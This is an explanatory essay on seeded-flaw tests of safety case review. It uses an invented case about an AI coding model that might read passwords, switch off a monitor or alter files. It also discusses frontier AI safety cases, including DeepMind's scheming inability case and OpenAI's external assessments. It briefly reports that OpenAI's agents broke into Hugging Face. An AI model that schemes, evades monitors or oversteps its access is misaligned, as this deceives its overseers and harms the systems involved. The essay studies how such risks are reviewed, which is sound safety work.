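# Seeded-flaw tests of safety case review: does acceptance track soundness?

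## Safety cases, soundness and the seeded-flaw test

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, cars and military equipment, and a regulator or a senior manager reads them before deciding whether the system may go ahead. In a seeded-flaw test of this review, an experimenter plants a known defect in a safety case, gives the case to reviewers without pointing out the defect, and records whether they find it and whether they approve the case. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers plant bugs in a program to learn how many a search finds.

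According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed, including health care and high-rise building safety. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system is safe. Only "valid" describes the argument itself rather than its effect on a reader, so a document can easily be compelling and comprehensible without being valid.

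The older way to assure a system is to list the checks its makers must carry out. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. They set 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit reason why meeting them makes the software good enough. A safety case states that reason explicitly, so a reviewer can challenge it.

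### Claims, evidence, inferences and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false. The top claim is the one the whole case is meant to support, and subclaims are the smaller statements beneath it. Evidence is what people have observed or measured, such as test results or inspection records. An inference is the step from evidence or subclaims to the claim they support. Together the inferences make up the assurance argument, a term engineers also use for security and reliability. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Rushby compares defeaters to hazards, since a reviewer can look for ways the argument could go wrong just as an engineer looks for ways the system could go wrong.

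Few safety cases are proofs. Their inferences are mostly inductive, meaning that they strongly suggest the claim without guaranteeing it, and Rushby concedes that there is no generally agreed method for assessing such arguments. He proposes confining all the doubt to the lowest subclaims, where reviewers weigh the evidence for each one and decide whether it meets a threshold. Every inference above that level must follow by strict logic. He calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether engineers can write real cases this way. It still distinguishes flaws in evidence, which may be too weak for its subclaim, from flaws in reasoning, where a conclusion does not follow.

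Many authors draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York. Claims, which GSN calls "goals", go in rectangles, with the main claim at the top. Evidence, which GSN calls "solutions", goes in circles at the bottom. The strategy, a short statement of how the subclaims are meant to support a claim together, goes in a parallelogram between the claim and its subclaims. Assumptions go in ovals at the side. Arrows run downward from each claim to whatever supports it. The basic notation has no shape for a defeater, though a later extension lets authors show that one element challenges another.

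Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) is a close alternative to GSN that draws its arrows in the opposite direction. Rushby finds a larger difference in emphasis. CAE authors may write at length to justify a step, while GSN authors rely on the diagram to convey most of the reasoning, so an inference in GSN can be little more than an arrow. But an argument in either notation can leave out the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues point to a published CAE argument about AI and cyberattacks that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

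### An invented argument about model M

Suppose a company wants its own engineers to use an AI model, M, for writing and running code. It worries that M might take unauthorised actions, such as reading passwords nobody gave it, switching off a monitor, or changing files outside its task. The safety team writes a short case with this top claim: *AI model M can be used for internal coding without unacceptable risk of unauthorised actions.* The case's strategy is to show that M lacks the ability to do serious harm of this kind. Three subclaims support the top claim, each with one item of evidence.

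| Subclaim (rectangle) | Evidence (circle) | A defeater that a reviewer might raise |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluations cover the relevant tasks. | A table that matches every kind of coding work in the company's logs to some of 200 test tasks, in each of which M can succeed only by an unauthorised action | Engineers also let M update live servers, and the logs leave that work out. |
| M scored below the danger threshold. | A results sheet: M succeeded at 6 of the 200 tasks, or 3%, against a threshold of 10% | The scoring script counted some successes as failures. |
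| The testers drew out M's full ability. | A testing log: the testers trained M on similar tasks, gave it tools, and allowed 50 attempts per task with no time limit | The testers used an early version of M, weaker than the one that engineers will get. |

These subclaims entail the top claim only if we also assume that a model below the 10% threshold cannot do unacceptable harm in this use. In GSN, this assumption would go in an oval. We grant it for now, though a real reviewer might not, since a model that succeeds 3% of the time may get many tries.

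### Soundness, acceptance, detection and safety

Four statements about M's safety case sound alike, and people slide from one to another.

- *The argument is sound.* Its evidence and premises hold, and they support the top claim to the confidence that the authors state.
- *The reviewer accepts it.* Someone has decided that the case is good enough for M to go ahead.
- *The review found its flaws.* The reviewer has picked out the defects that are really there. A reviewer can do that and still accept the case, having judged the defects minor, or can miss them all and reject the case because of something harmless.
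- *M is safe.* This is a fact about M and the company's computers, whatever anyone has written about them.

A safety case can be unsound even when the system it covers is safe. Suppose that the testers stopped every attempt after ten minutes, while M was still making progress. The claim that they drew out M's full ability then has no support, and the score of 3% shows little. But suppose also that M would have failed those tasks however long it ran. The reviewer overlooks the time limit and accepts the case, the engineers use M for a year, and nothing bad happens. That year looks like a success for the company's review process, and the company will probably test M's more capable successor in the same way.

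A good safety record is therefore weak evidence about reviewers unless it is very long. Aviation has such a record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aeroplane incident to faulty software, not counting faults in the software's requirements. He added that this history becomes less relevant as methods and systems change. Developers of new AI models have no comparable record.

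### What rests on these reviews in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Safety cases entered this field largely as a plan for later. In 2024 AISI noted that Anthropic had put "affirmative cases" into a sketch of its policy for more dangerous models, and that Google DeepMind's policy named a "safety case with red team validation" for one level of safeguards. (A red team tries to break the safeguards.) AISI also wrote that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time, and set out to publish sketches instead. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a partial case about scheming, the risk that a model covertly works against its developer. The person who led a review of that case also co-wrote *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and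 colleagues, 2026).

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has since tied safety cases to decisions about training. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, addresses an earlier decision, whether to continue training. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. Ideally, the company writes, this documentation would amount to a safety case.

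The proposed reviewers are the company's own senior staff. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several of them, such as a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would read the safety case, and each could veto the run. The run's leaders would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If practice follows the guidelines, a run proceeds when these few executives find the safety case good enough.

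OpenAI says that it is still working on a framework for safety cases. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The case for M would therefore fall outside them, because it concerns internal use.

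Outside reviewers came in that November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four research groups that would examine its models and safeguards from the inside: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company linking the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces OpenAI's statement that the assessments are "complementing our safety cases", along with the four claims that Apollo will assess:

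- training did not give the model an incentive for subversion;
- strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These could serve unchanged as the subclaims of a safety case. The one about strong evaluations raises the same worry as the claim that M's testers drew out its full ability.

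More may soon depend on such judgements. Around the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive and its president proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), reports that the proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced or what role governments might have. Whoever enforces them would have to decide whether to accept each company's demonstration.

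### Why acceptance may part from soundness

The people who write a safety case usually want it to pass. M's safety team works for the company that wants to use M, and even honest authors tend to look for what supports their view. Rushby treats this tendency, confirmation bias, as the chief human weakness in assessing safety cases. He recommends vigorous criticism by several reviewers with different points of view, but doubts that most cases will get it. A case written for a single system may have no readers beyond its developers and the regulator, whereas a whole industry argues over a shared guideline before adopting it. He also suspects that people may be unable to assess very large arguments reliably. Feakins and colleagues use the safety engineers' term "paper safety" for a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise, rubber-stamping a conclusion already reached.

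Reviewers also see mostly what the developer shows them. A reviewer reading M's testing log learns about a ten-minute limit only if the testers wrote it down. AISI makes the related point that a red team's failure to break a safeguard is useful evidence only with a further argument that the team was capable and had good reason to try hard. The reviewer generally gets that argument from the developer too.

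Outside assessors do not escape the problem. Transluce will see safety case documentation during its six weeks at OpenAI, but by the terms set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access and may request redactions before publication. Transluce takes no payment, keeps editorial control and will report which requests OpenAI declined, so readers should at least learn where some of the gaps are. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher about the programme, and objects in particular that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

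Reviewers also run short of time. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers.

Polish may also affect whether reviewers accept a safety case. Barrett and colleagues argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because only people who did could produce one. They think that haste and AI-generated documents are breaking this link, since a text can look coherent even when nobody behind it understands the system. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their paper proposes a way to assess understanding and tries it on two scenarios, one of them about a fictional robotics company that wants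 an AI agent to write code for its products. It would take an experiment to measure how often reviewers accept a bad argument because the document is well written.

### The test in four steps

1. *Take a starting argument.* The experimenter picks a safety case and checks it as far as possible. Here it is the case for M, with the testing log as the table gives it.
2. *Plant a flaw and record it.* In a second copy, the log states that the testers stopped each attempt after ten minutes, often while M was still making progress. Everything else stays the same. The experimenter notes where the flaw is, what is wrong, and that it is fatal, meaning that it leaves the top claim unsupported at the confidence stated.
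3. *Have it reviewed.* Reviewers read the flawed copy as they would read any other case, list the problems they see, and accept or reject it.
4. *Compare.* Other reviewers do the same with the unflawed copy, and the experimenter sets the two groups of results side by side.

The two copies are a matched pair, differing only in the seeded flaw. If comparable groups of reviewers each judge one copy and their acceptance rates differ, the difference is due to either the flaw or chance.

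The detection rate is the share of seeded flaws that reviewers report and identify correctly, so a vague complaint about the testing does not count. The false rejection rate is the share of sound arguments that reviewers reject. An experimenter needs both figures because a reviewer who objects to everything will detect many seeded flaws but also reject sound arguments.

In a hypothetical test, 30 people review the flawed copy and 18 of them name the time limit, a detection rate of 60%. Of those 18, 13 reject the case and 5 accept it because they think the limit is minor. Of the 12 who miss the flaw, 3 reject the case for other reasons and 9 accept it. So 14 of the 30, or 47%, approve an argument they should reject. Another 30 people review the unflawed copy, and 6 reject it. If that copy really is sound, the false rejection rate is 20%. Acceptance falls from 80% to 47% when the flaw is present,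 so it loosely tracks soundness for this flaw and these reviewers. If both groups had accepted at 80%, a reviewer's approval would have given no information about whether the flaw was present, even if everyone who reviewed the flawed copy had mentioned the time limit in their comments.

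## Fault seeding in software and what carries over

Harlan Mills, a mathematician who worked on software at IBM, proposed error seeding in the early 1970s. Testers have trouble knowing when to stop because they can't count the faults they miss. Mills proposed planting faults in the program before testing and keeping a list of them. The share of planted faults that testers find gives a rough estimate of the share of ordinary faults they have found.

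### Estimating what the testers missed

Native faults are the ones that programmers made by accident, and seeded faults are the ones that somebody planted. Suppose that testers are equally likely to find either kind. Then the two shares should be about equal:

native faults found ÷ all native faults = seeded faults found ÷ all seeded faults

The experimenter knows three of these four numbers. Solving for the fourth gives the estimate:

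all native faults = native faults found × all seeded faults ÷ seeded faults found

Suppose someone plants 20 faults in a program, and testers find 12 of them along with 30 native faults. The testers have found 60% of the seeded faults. If they also found 60% of the native faults, the program had 30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50 native faults, and 20 of those remain undetected.

Chance makes this estimate imprecise. If testers find 12 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%, which would put the number of native faults between about 37 and 83. Planting more faults narrows that range.

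It does not address the bigger problem, the assumption that testers find both kinds equally often. If they find native faults only half as often as seeded ones, they have found 30% of the native faults, so the program had about 100 and 70 remain. If native faults are easier to find and the testers have found 90% of them, the program had about 33 and 3 remain. In all three cases, the testers have recorded the same 12 seeded faults and 30 native ones.

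### Whether artificial faults behave like real ones

Software researchers have studied this assumption mostly through mutation testing, which measures how good a program's automated tests are. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus or a deleted statement. Engineers run the tests on every mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail. A few mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can catch them, and no algorithm can identify all of them.

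Programmers' mistakes are often more complicated than a changed plus sign, and fixing one may mean rewriting several lines. People who use mutants rely on the coupling effect, the idea that tests good enough to catch many simple faults will also catch complicated ones. Researchers can check whether it holds for real faults.

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared mutants with faults in eight programs. One program, Space, came from the European Space Agency and had 38 real faults that had been corrected during testing and use. The other seven were much smaller and had faults that engineers had planted by hand. For each program, they drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and compared the share of mutants each set caught with the share of faults it caught. On Space, the medians nearly matched, at 75% for mutants and 76% for real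 faults. On the other seven, the tests caught a smaller share of the hand-planted faults than of the mutants, by 22 percentage points on average.

The hand-planted faults were unusually hard to find. On average, a real fault in Space made 14% of the test cases fail, against 3.5% for a hand-planted fault in the other programs. Ten people had planted those faults, mostly without knowing of each other's work, and had tried to make them as realistic as possible. But the original experimenters then discarded the 38% of faults that 350 or more tests caught, and another 18% that were too hard to find. So each remaining fault could look realistic even though the set was too hard to find overall. Planted faults like these would make Mills's formula overestimate how many native faults remain.

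This evidence is limited because only Space had real faults, no program had both real and hand-planted faults, and Space was at least ten times as long as any of the other programs. Andrews and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations, for instance by varying the number of tests, but they asked for replications on more programs with real faults.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied far more real faults in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* From 1,179 candidate bug fixes in five open-source Java programs, they kept 357 in which they could reproduce the fault with a test and separate the fix from unrelated changes. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it, to see whether adding that test also caught more mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. For another 10%, they judged that a better choice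 of automatic changes, such as swapping two inputs of the same type, would help. They could find no suitable kind of change for the remaining 17%, and concluded that results from mutants do not extend to such faults.

They also found that test suites which caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults, even after they allowed for how much of the program each suite ran. This supports using mutants to compare two test suites, but gives less support to reading a mutation score as the share of real faults the tests would catch. Developers had eventually found all 357 faults and could expose them with a test. Undiscovered faults, which Mills wanted to count, may be different.

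Later results are mixed, and seem to depend on what the mutants are for. In *Using Controlled Numbers of Real Faults and Mutants*, Paterson, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2018) found that tests reordered to reveal failures early took longer to reach real faults than to reach mutants, and concluded that mutants are not a surrogate for real faults. One possible reason, given in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), is that a tool may spread mutants more evenly through a program than programmers spread their mistakes.

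According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), nobody had systematically studied how well mutants match real faults in deep-learning programs, partly because those faults are hard to reproduce. Earlier researchers had reproduced only 52% of the faults in curated collections. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) treats mutants as a valid substitute for real faults in many settings, but warns that the standard changes used to create them may over-represent simple arithmetic and logical bugs and under-represent faulty algorithms.

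### Experiments on people reading for faults

All of this concerns automated tests. Reviewing a safety case is more like software inspection, in which people look for faults by reading a document, without running anything. Several inspection experiments used requirements specifications, which state what a program must do. Like safety cases, these specifications are largely prose and can have omissions.

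Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, describe an experiment with 48 graduate students and a replication with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Teams of three inspected a 24-page specification for a water-level monitor and a 31-page one for a car's cruise control. Each person read alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to pool its findings. The experimenters scored teams against the native faults they had found in the documents, 42 in the first and 26 in the second, and planted none. Any fault the experimenters had missed was not counted, so the true detection rates may have been lower than reported.

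Each team used one of three methods. Ad hoc reviewers got a list of fault types and no further help. Checklist reviewers also got detailed questions like those that companies use. Scenario reviewers each got a procedure for one class of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types, so the three members of a team looked for different things. Among professionals, scenario teams found 38% of the faults, compared with 21% for teams using the other methods. Among students, the figures were 51% and 35%. The gain is large, especially since the scenarios addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered.

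Checklists were no better than ad hoc reading. Among the professionals they were worse, at 17% against 24% on one document and 15% against 27% on the other, though each average comes from only two teams. Porter and Votta's design could also have favoured scenarios. Teams that started with scenarios had to keep using them in the second round, since they could hardly unlearn the method, so an able team that happened to start with them would have counted twice in favour of scenarios.

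The meetings added nothing overall. Professionals first noticed 5.0% of the faults at the meeting, but failed to report another 6.7% that somebody had found while reading alone. For students, the gain was 3.9% and the loss 7.2%. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues talked some reviewers out of real faults, or that reviewers forgot or could not reconstruct what they had seen. An experimenter who records only a panel's joint report would therefore miss some flaws that its members had noticed.

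The students outscored the professionals with all three methods, but almost every statistical comparison came out the same way for both groups. Porter and Votta take this as a reason not to dismiss experiments on students. That seems fair if the aim is to learn which method works better, but the students' scores do not show what share of faults professionals find, because the two groups scored differently.

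A further problem with inspections of real products is that nobody knows how many defects there are to find. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, followed 88 inspections over 18 months while Lucent developers wrote software for a telephone switching system. The researchers randomly assigned each inspection one, two or four reviewers and one or two sessions. Neither choice significantly affected how many defects people found, though some combinations delayed the work considerably.

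This null result is weaker than it looks, because Porter and colleagues used a rough measure that could easily have missed a real benefit from extra reviewers. They could not know how many defects the code contained, so they counted defects found per thousand lines, a measure they admit is inaccurate. They tried capture-recapture, which estimates the total from the overlap between reviewers' findings, but gave it up partly because reviewers often found entirely different defects.

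### Planted defects and reading from a perspective

Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, avoided this problem by planting the defects. In perspective-based reading, each member of a team reads a requirements document as one of the people who will have to use it, and produces something that person would need. A reader acting as a tester writes a test for each requirement and checks, for example, whether another requirement would call for a similar test but a contradictory result. A designer sketches a design, and a user drafts a manual. In the case for model M, one reviewer might plan a repeat of the evaluation, and would need to know how long each attempt had lasted.

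The subjects were professional software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in a 1994 pilot and 14 in a second run in 1995. They read specifications for a cash machine and a parking garage, with 29 and 27 planted defects, and two NASA documents with 15 each. They read two of the four documents with their usual technique on the first day and, after training, the other two from a particular perspective. Basili and colleagues could not get enough people to compare real teams, so they simulated teams of three by pooling what individuals had found.

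| Average share of planted defects found | One reader, usual technique | One reader, perspective | Simulated team, usual technique | Simulated team, perspectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, cash machine and garage | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| 1994, NASA documents | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
| 1995, cash machine and garage | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| 1995, NASA documents | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

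The team gains in 1995 were statistically significant for both kinds of document. For single readers, the only significant gain was in 1995, on the cash machine and garage documents. Readers with more years of experience in their assigned role did not tend to find more defects.

Everyone used the usual technique first, and no control group used it on both days, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Basili and colleagues acknowledge this. They wanted to offer all the volunteers some training in return for their time, and could not have afforded many more people anyway.

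The NASA rows show a much bigger difference that has nothing to do with perspectives. Readers from the same organisation, using their usual technique on the same kind of document, found 14% of the planted defects in 1994 and 47% in 1995. Between the two runs, Basili and colleagues had shortened the NASA documents, added a training session for them, and moved the readers from their own desks to a classroom. The readers were also different people. The effects of these changes cannot be separated using the data. Anyone who quotes a detection rate should therefore say how long the document was and under what conditions people read it.

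Basili and colleagues also lacked a complete list of the defects in their specifications, even though they had planted defects themselves. During the pilot they found unintended inconsistencies, and they corrected some sentences before the second run. They settled on final lists only after several rounds of discussion and marking by two graders, who did not know which technique each reader had used.

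The lists changed afterwards. Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues (2004), in *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project*, gave the cash machine and garage documents to Brazilian undergraduates, and they count 37 and 32 defects where the original experiment has 29 and 27. They mention that the experimental materials had evolved over several replications and that they had trouble finding matching versions. A longer list lowers a reader's score for the same number of defects found, since ten defects are 34% of 29 but only 27% of 37.

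Their results also complicate the case for perspective-based reading, which they compared with a checklist rather than with the readers' usual technique. In the first replication, perspective readers did better on one document, but individual checklist readers found a larger share of the defects in the other. On this evidence, perspectives probably help some readers with some documents. There is better evidence that teams benefit overall when their members are given different things to look for. Porter and Votta found this with native faults, and Basili and colleagues found it with planted ones.

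### Misjudging one's own results

If reviewers knew which methods worked best for them, nobody would need these experiments to choose one. Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2024), in *On (Mis)Perceptions of Testing Effectiveness*, put that to the test with final-year computing students in Madrid. Each student applied three techniques to three small programs, a different one each time:

- equivalence partitioning, which means choosing tests from groups of inputs that the program should treat alike;
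- branch testing, which means choosing tests so that every decision in the code goes each way at least once;
- code reading by stepwise abstraction, a method that Basili and colleagues credit to Mills.

Vegas and colleagues planted seven faults in each program and made sure that every technique could find all of them, although in one version one fault hid another by mistake. Afterwards they asked the students which technique had found them the most faults. Of the 23 who answered, 11 were wrong. On average, the technique these 11 named had found 31 percentage points fewer of the faults than their best one, or about two faults out of seven. A replication confirmed the findings and suggested that people judge a technique by how well they think they applied it.

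The students had some excuse, because they were new to these techniques and, when using the two testing techniques, never ran the tests they had written. The experimenters gave them other tests to run, so they had no direct way to see how well their own had worked. Their judgments were closest to correct for code reading, where they had written down each fault they found. But safety case reviewers also rarely get feedback and may never hear what they missed. Their confidence in a method is poor evidence that it works until somebody checks the method against a list of known flaws.

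### From programs to arguments

That list is the most useful thing a seeded-flaw test takes from software. With planted flaws, an experimenter can calculate what share a reviewer found, which Porter and colleagues could not do for any of their 88 inspections. Controlled comparison also carries over, so the experimenter can assign reviewers to methods at random, hide the method from the people who score the results, and compare the groups on the same document. Basili and colleagues never gave anyone the same document twice, because readers cannot forget the defects they found the first time. The two copies of M's safety case go to different people for the same reason.

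Proof that a fault is real does not carry over. Just and colleagues accepted something as a fault only if some test failed on the old program and passed on the corrected one. If one reviewer of M's case calls the ten-minute limit fatal and another calls it trivial, nobody can run the argument to see who is right, so somebody has to judge the reasoning. The testers could run M again without the limit, but that would test M rather than the argument, which can be unsound even if M is safe.

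Omissions make that judgement harder. Half the categories in Porter and Votta's list of fault types are things that a specification leaves out, such as functions or performance requirements. A reader can at least compare a specification with what the system is supposed to do. Deleting a necessary statement from a program usually causes a failure that a test can catch. But deleting the sentence about live servers from a description of how engineers use M leaves a document that still reads well. Reviewers could also name many other things that the case does not mention, most of which would make no difference, so an experimenter needs a way to decide which omissions count as flaws.

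Many weaknesses in arguments are also matters of degree. M's testers allowed 50 attempts per task. With one attempt, the evaluation would provide little evidence about what M can do, and with 40 it would probably be fine. The argument doesn't become unsound at any particular number in between unless the case specifies a confidence level and somebody works out how many attempts that level requires. An experimenter who plants "one attempt" will probably measure a higher detection rate than one who plants "fifteen", although both have planted the same kind of flaw in the same place.

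Mills's formula is hard to apply to safety cases. It needs a count of the native flaws that reviewers found, and careful reviewers may count the same weak passage as one flaw, three or none. Even an accurate count would be of little use to whoever has to approve M, because a case with twenty trivial flaws may still support its top claim, while a case with one fatal flaw does not.

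## Finding starting arguments whose soundness is known

In the hypothetical test of M's safety case, 6 of the 30 people who read the unflawed copy rejected it, a false rejection rate of 20%. That figure assumes that the unflawed copy is sound. Suppose instead that the table of tasks does leave out M's work on live servers, that this omission makes the case unsound, and that the six rejected it for that reason. The experimenter would record the same numbers, but the six would have been right and the other 24 would have accepted an unsound argument.

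A starting argument can have minor flaws and still count as sound. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating safety case review, cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly's criterion that a case is acceptable if it has no major flaws in reasoning or weaknesses in evidence. Even this is hard to establish, because somebody has to rule out every fatal flaw, including those in unwritten assumptions, whereas finding one is enough to show that an argument is unsound. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that safety cases often contain unwritten assumptions and that practitioners often struggle to search systematically for defeaters, which are reasons an argument might fail.

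### Two reviewers and three industrial cases

The easiest approach would be to take a safety case that professionals wrote for a real system and assume that it is sound. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, give good reason not to. They collected eight public safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow:

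- a case for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, so that the same airspace can hold more traffic;
- a case for storing radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, for at least ten million years;
- a preliminary study for a safety case covering the whole of European airspace.

Two of the paper's four authors separately read each case. They marked each passage where the reasoning looked faulty and wrote down why. Then they merged their lists and agreed on which comments described real fallacies. They assessed the arguments, not whether the systems were safe.

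| Safety case | Reviewer A's finds | Reviewer B's finds | Distinct fallacies | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Opalinus Clay | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

Both reviewers later decided that one of the three fallacies Reviewer A reported in the Opalinus Clay case was valid reasoning. That leaves 45 fallacies across the three cases, only 8 of which were found by both reviewers.

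One claim in the aircraft separation case is that there is enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training is valid. Four premises support it, but three state only that somebody has specified parts of the training, which doesn't help a reader decide whether the training is good. In the whole-airspace study, both reviewers objected that the argument bases the safety of the whole on the safety of each region and omits what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. Both found the Opalinus Clay case the most convincing of the three.

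These tallies may make the cases look worse than they were. Two of the three were preliminary, and for those the reviewers read only the GSN diagrams, nine pages in one case and two in the other. The surrounding text may have filled some of the gaps. The reviewers also expected to find fallacies, and they did not say how many were serious enough to undermine a top claim. Still, an experimenter who relied on reviewer B alone would have accepted the Opalinus Clay case as flawless and missed 11 of the 29 fallacies in the aircraft separation case. Greenwell and colleagues drew up a list of common fallacies from their results and planned trials to see whether it helps reviewers.

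### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

When two reviewers find mostly different flaws, there are probably others that both missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations. They catch some deer, mark and release them, then catch a second batch later. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of the herd.

This method is called capture-recapture. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, trace its use in software back to Mills, whose planted faults correspond to the marked deer. With two reviewers, nobody needs to plant anything, because the flaws that reviewer A finds can serve as the marked ones:

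total flaws = A's finds × B's finds ÷ shared finds

In the aircraft separation case, reviewer A found 4 of the 18 fallacies that reviewer B found, or 22%. If A found 22% of all the fallacies in the case, then the 15 that A found imply a total of 15 × 18 ÷ 4, or about 68. The reviewers found 29 between them, so about 39 would remain. The same formula gives 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 fallacies for the whole-airspace study, of which 6 would remain. It can't be used for the Opalinus Clay case, where the reviewers found no fallacies in common, because it would require dividing by zero. Greenwell and colleagues did not make these calculations. They used two reviewers to get a fuller list of fallacies and had not set out to compare the reviewers.

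The estimate of 68 is very unreliable because 15 of the 29 fallacies were instances of one repeated bad inference. B flagged every instance, while A flagged the first few and then chose to ignore the rest. All four fallacies that both A and B found were among these 15. If A had flagged every instance, A would have found 26 fallacies, 15 of them shared with B, and the estimate would be about 31, with only 2 unfound. If the repeated inference counts as one flaw, A found 12 flaws, B found 4 and they shared 1, which gives an estimate of 48, with 33 unfound.

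The reviewers also seem to have disagreed about what counts as a fallacy. Each flagged two passages as ambiguous or misleading, with none in common. B may well have read the two that A flagged and thought them clear. Under the formula, such disagreement counts as a sign of hidden flaws.

Other errors push the estimate down. If some flaws are easy to spot, both reviewers will tend to find those, which increases the overlap and makes the total look smaller. Briand and colleagues measured how far such estimates miss, using results from the NASA developers who read requirements documents in the usual way for Basili and colleagues. Since the experimenters had a list of the defects in each document, Briand and colleagues could compare the estimates with the number on the list. (They write that these defects arose by accident while people were writing the documents or came to light in later development,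 whereas Basili and colleagues describe planting defects.)

They simulated inspections by pooling the defects found by two or more readers, and tried several versions of the formula, some of which allow for some defects being harder to find than others. Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four readers, no version was accurate enough to use. With four or more, the versions that allowed for differences in difficulty had a median error of 5% to 16%, though individual estimates varied a lot. An experimenter screening a starting argument this way should therefore use at least four reviewers, keep them apart, and tell them in advance how to count repeats.

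### Native flaws in well-known arguments

Years of scrutiny do not guarantee a sound argument. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, had already gone through several rounds of review and revision when Graydon and Kelly (2013) examined it in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*. They wrote out its implicit reasoning as a GSN argument, which Graydon then searched for weaknesses. This took one researcher several weeks.

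Graydon raised 173 issues and kept 121 after re-examining each one. Sixty of the 121 concerned missing or inadequate evidence. For example, the standard does not require complete evidence that a product was built from the source code the developer supplied for evaluation. If it was built from something else, reviewing that code shows nothing about the product. Graydon was not a security specialist, and he and Kelly concede that they have no objective way to measure how serious an issue is. But if even a quarter of the 121 are real, the argument would be a poor choice for the sound copy in a test.

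Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case about scheming is a more recent example. Its top claim is that a model in internal use could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned, meaning that its goals conflicted with its developer's intentions. DeepMind argues that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It presents tests on which its model Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly as evidence that the model lacks these abilities.

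In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published an external review of the case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people had each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They list 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already noted itself. Among their objections are these:

- The top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument deals only with harm through scheming.
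- Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness depend on the same ability, noticing that a task is impossible unless the model changes a configuration file.
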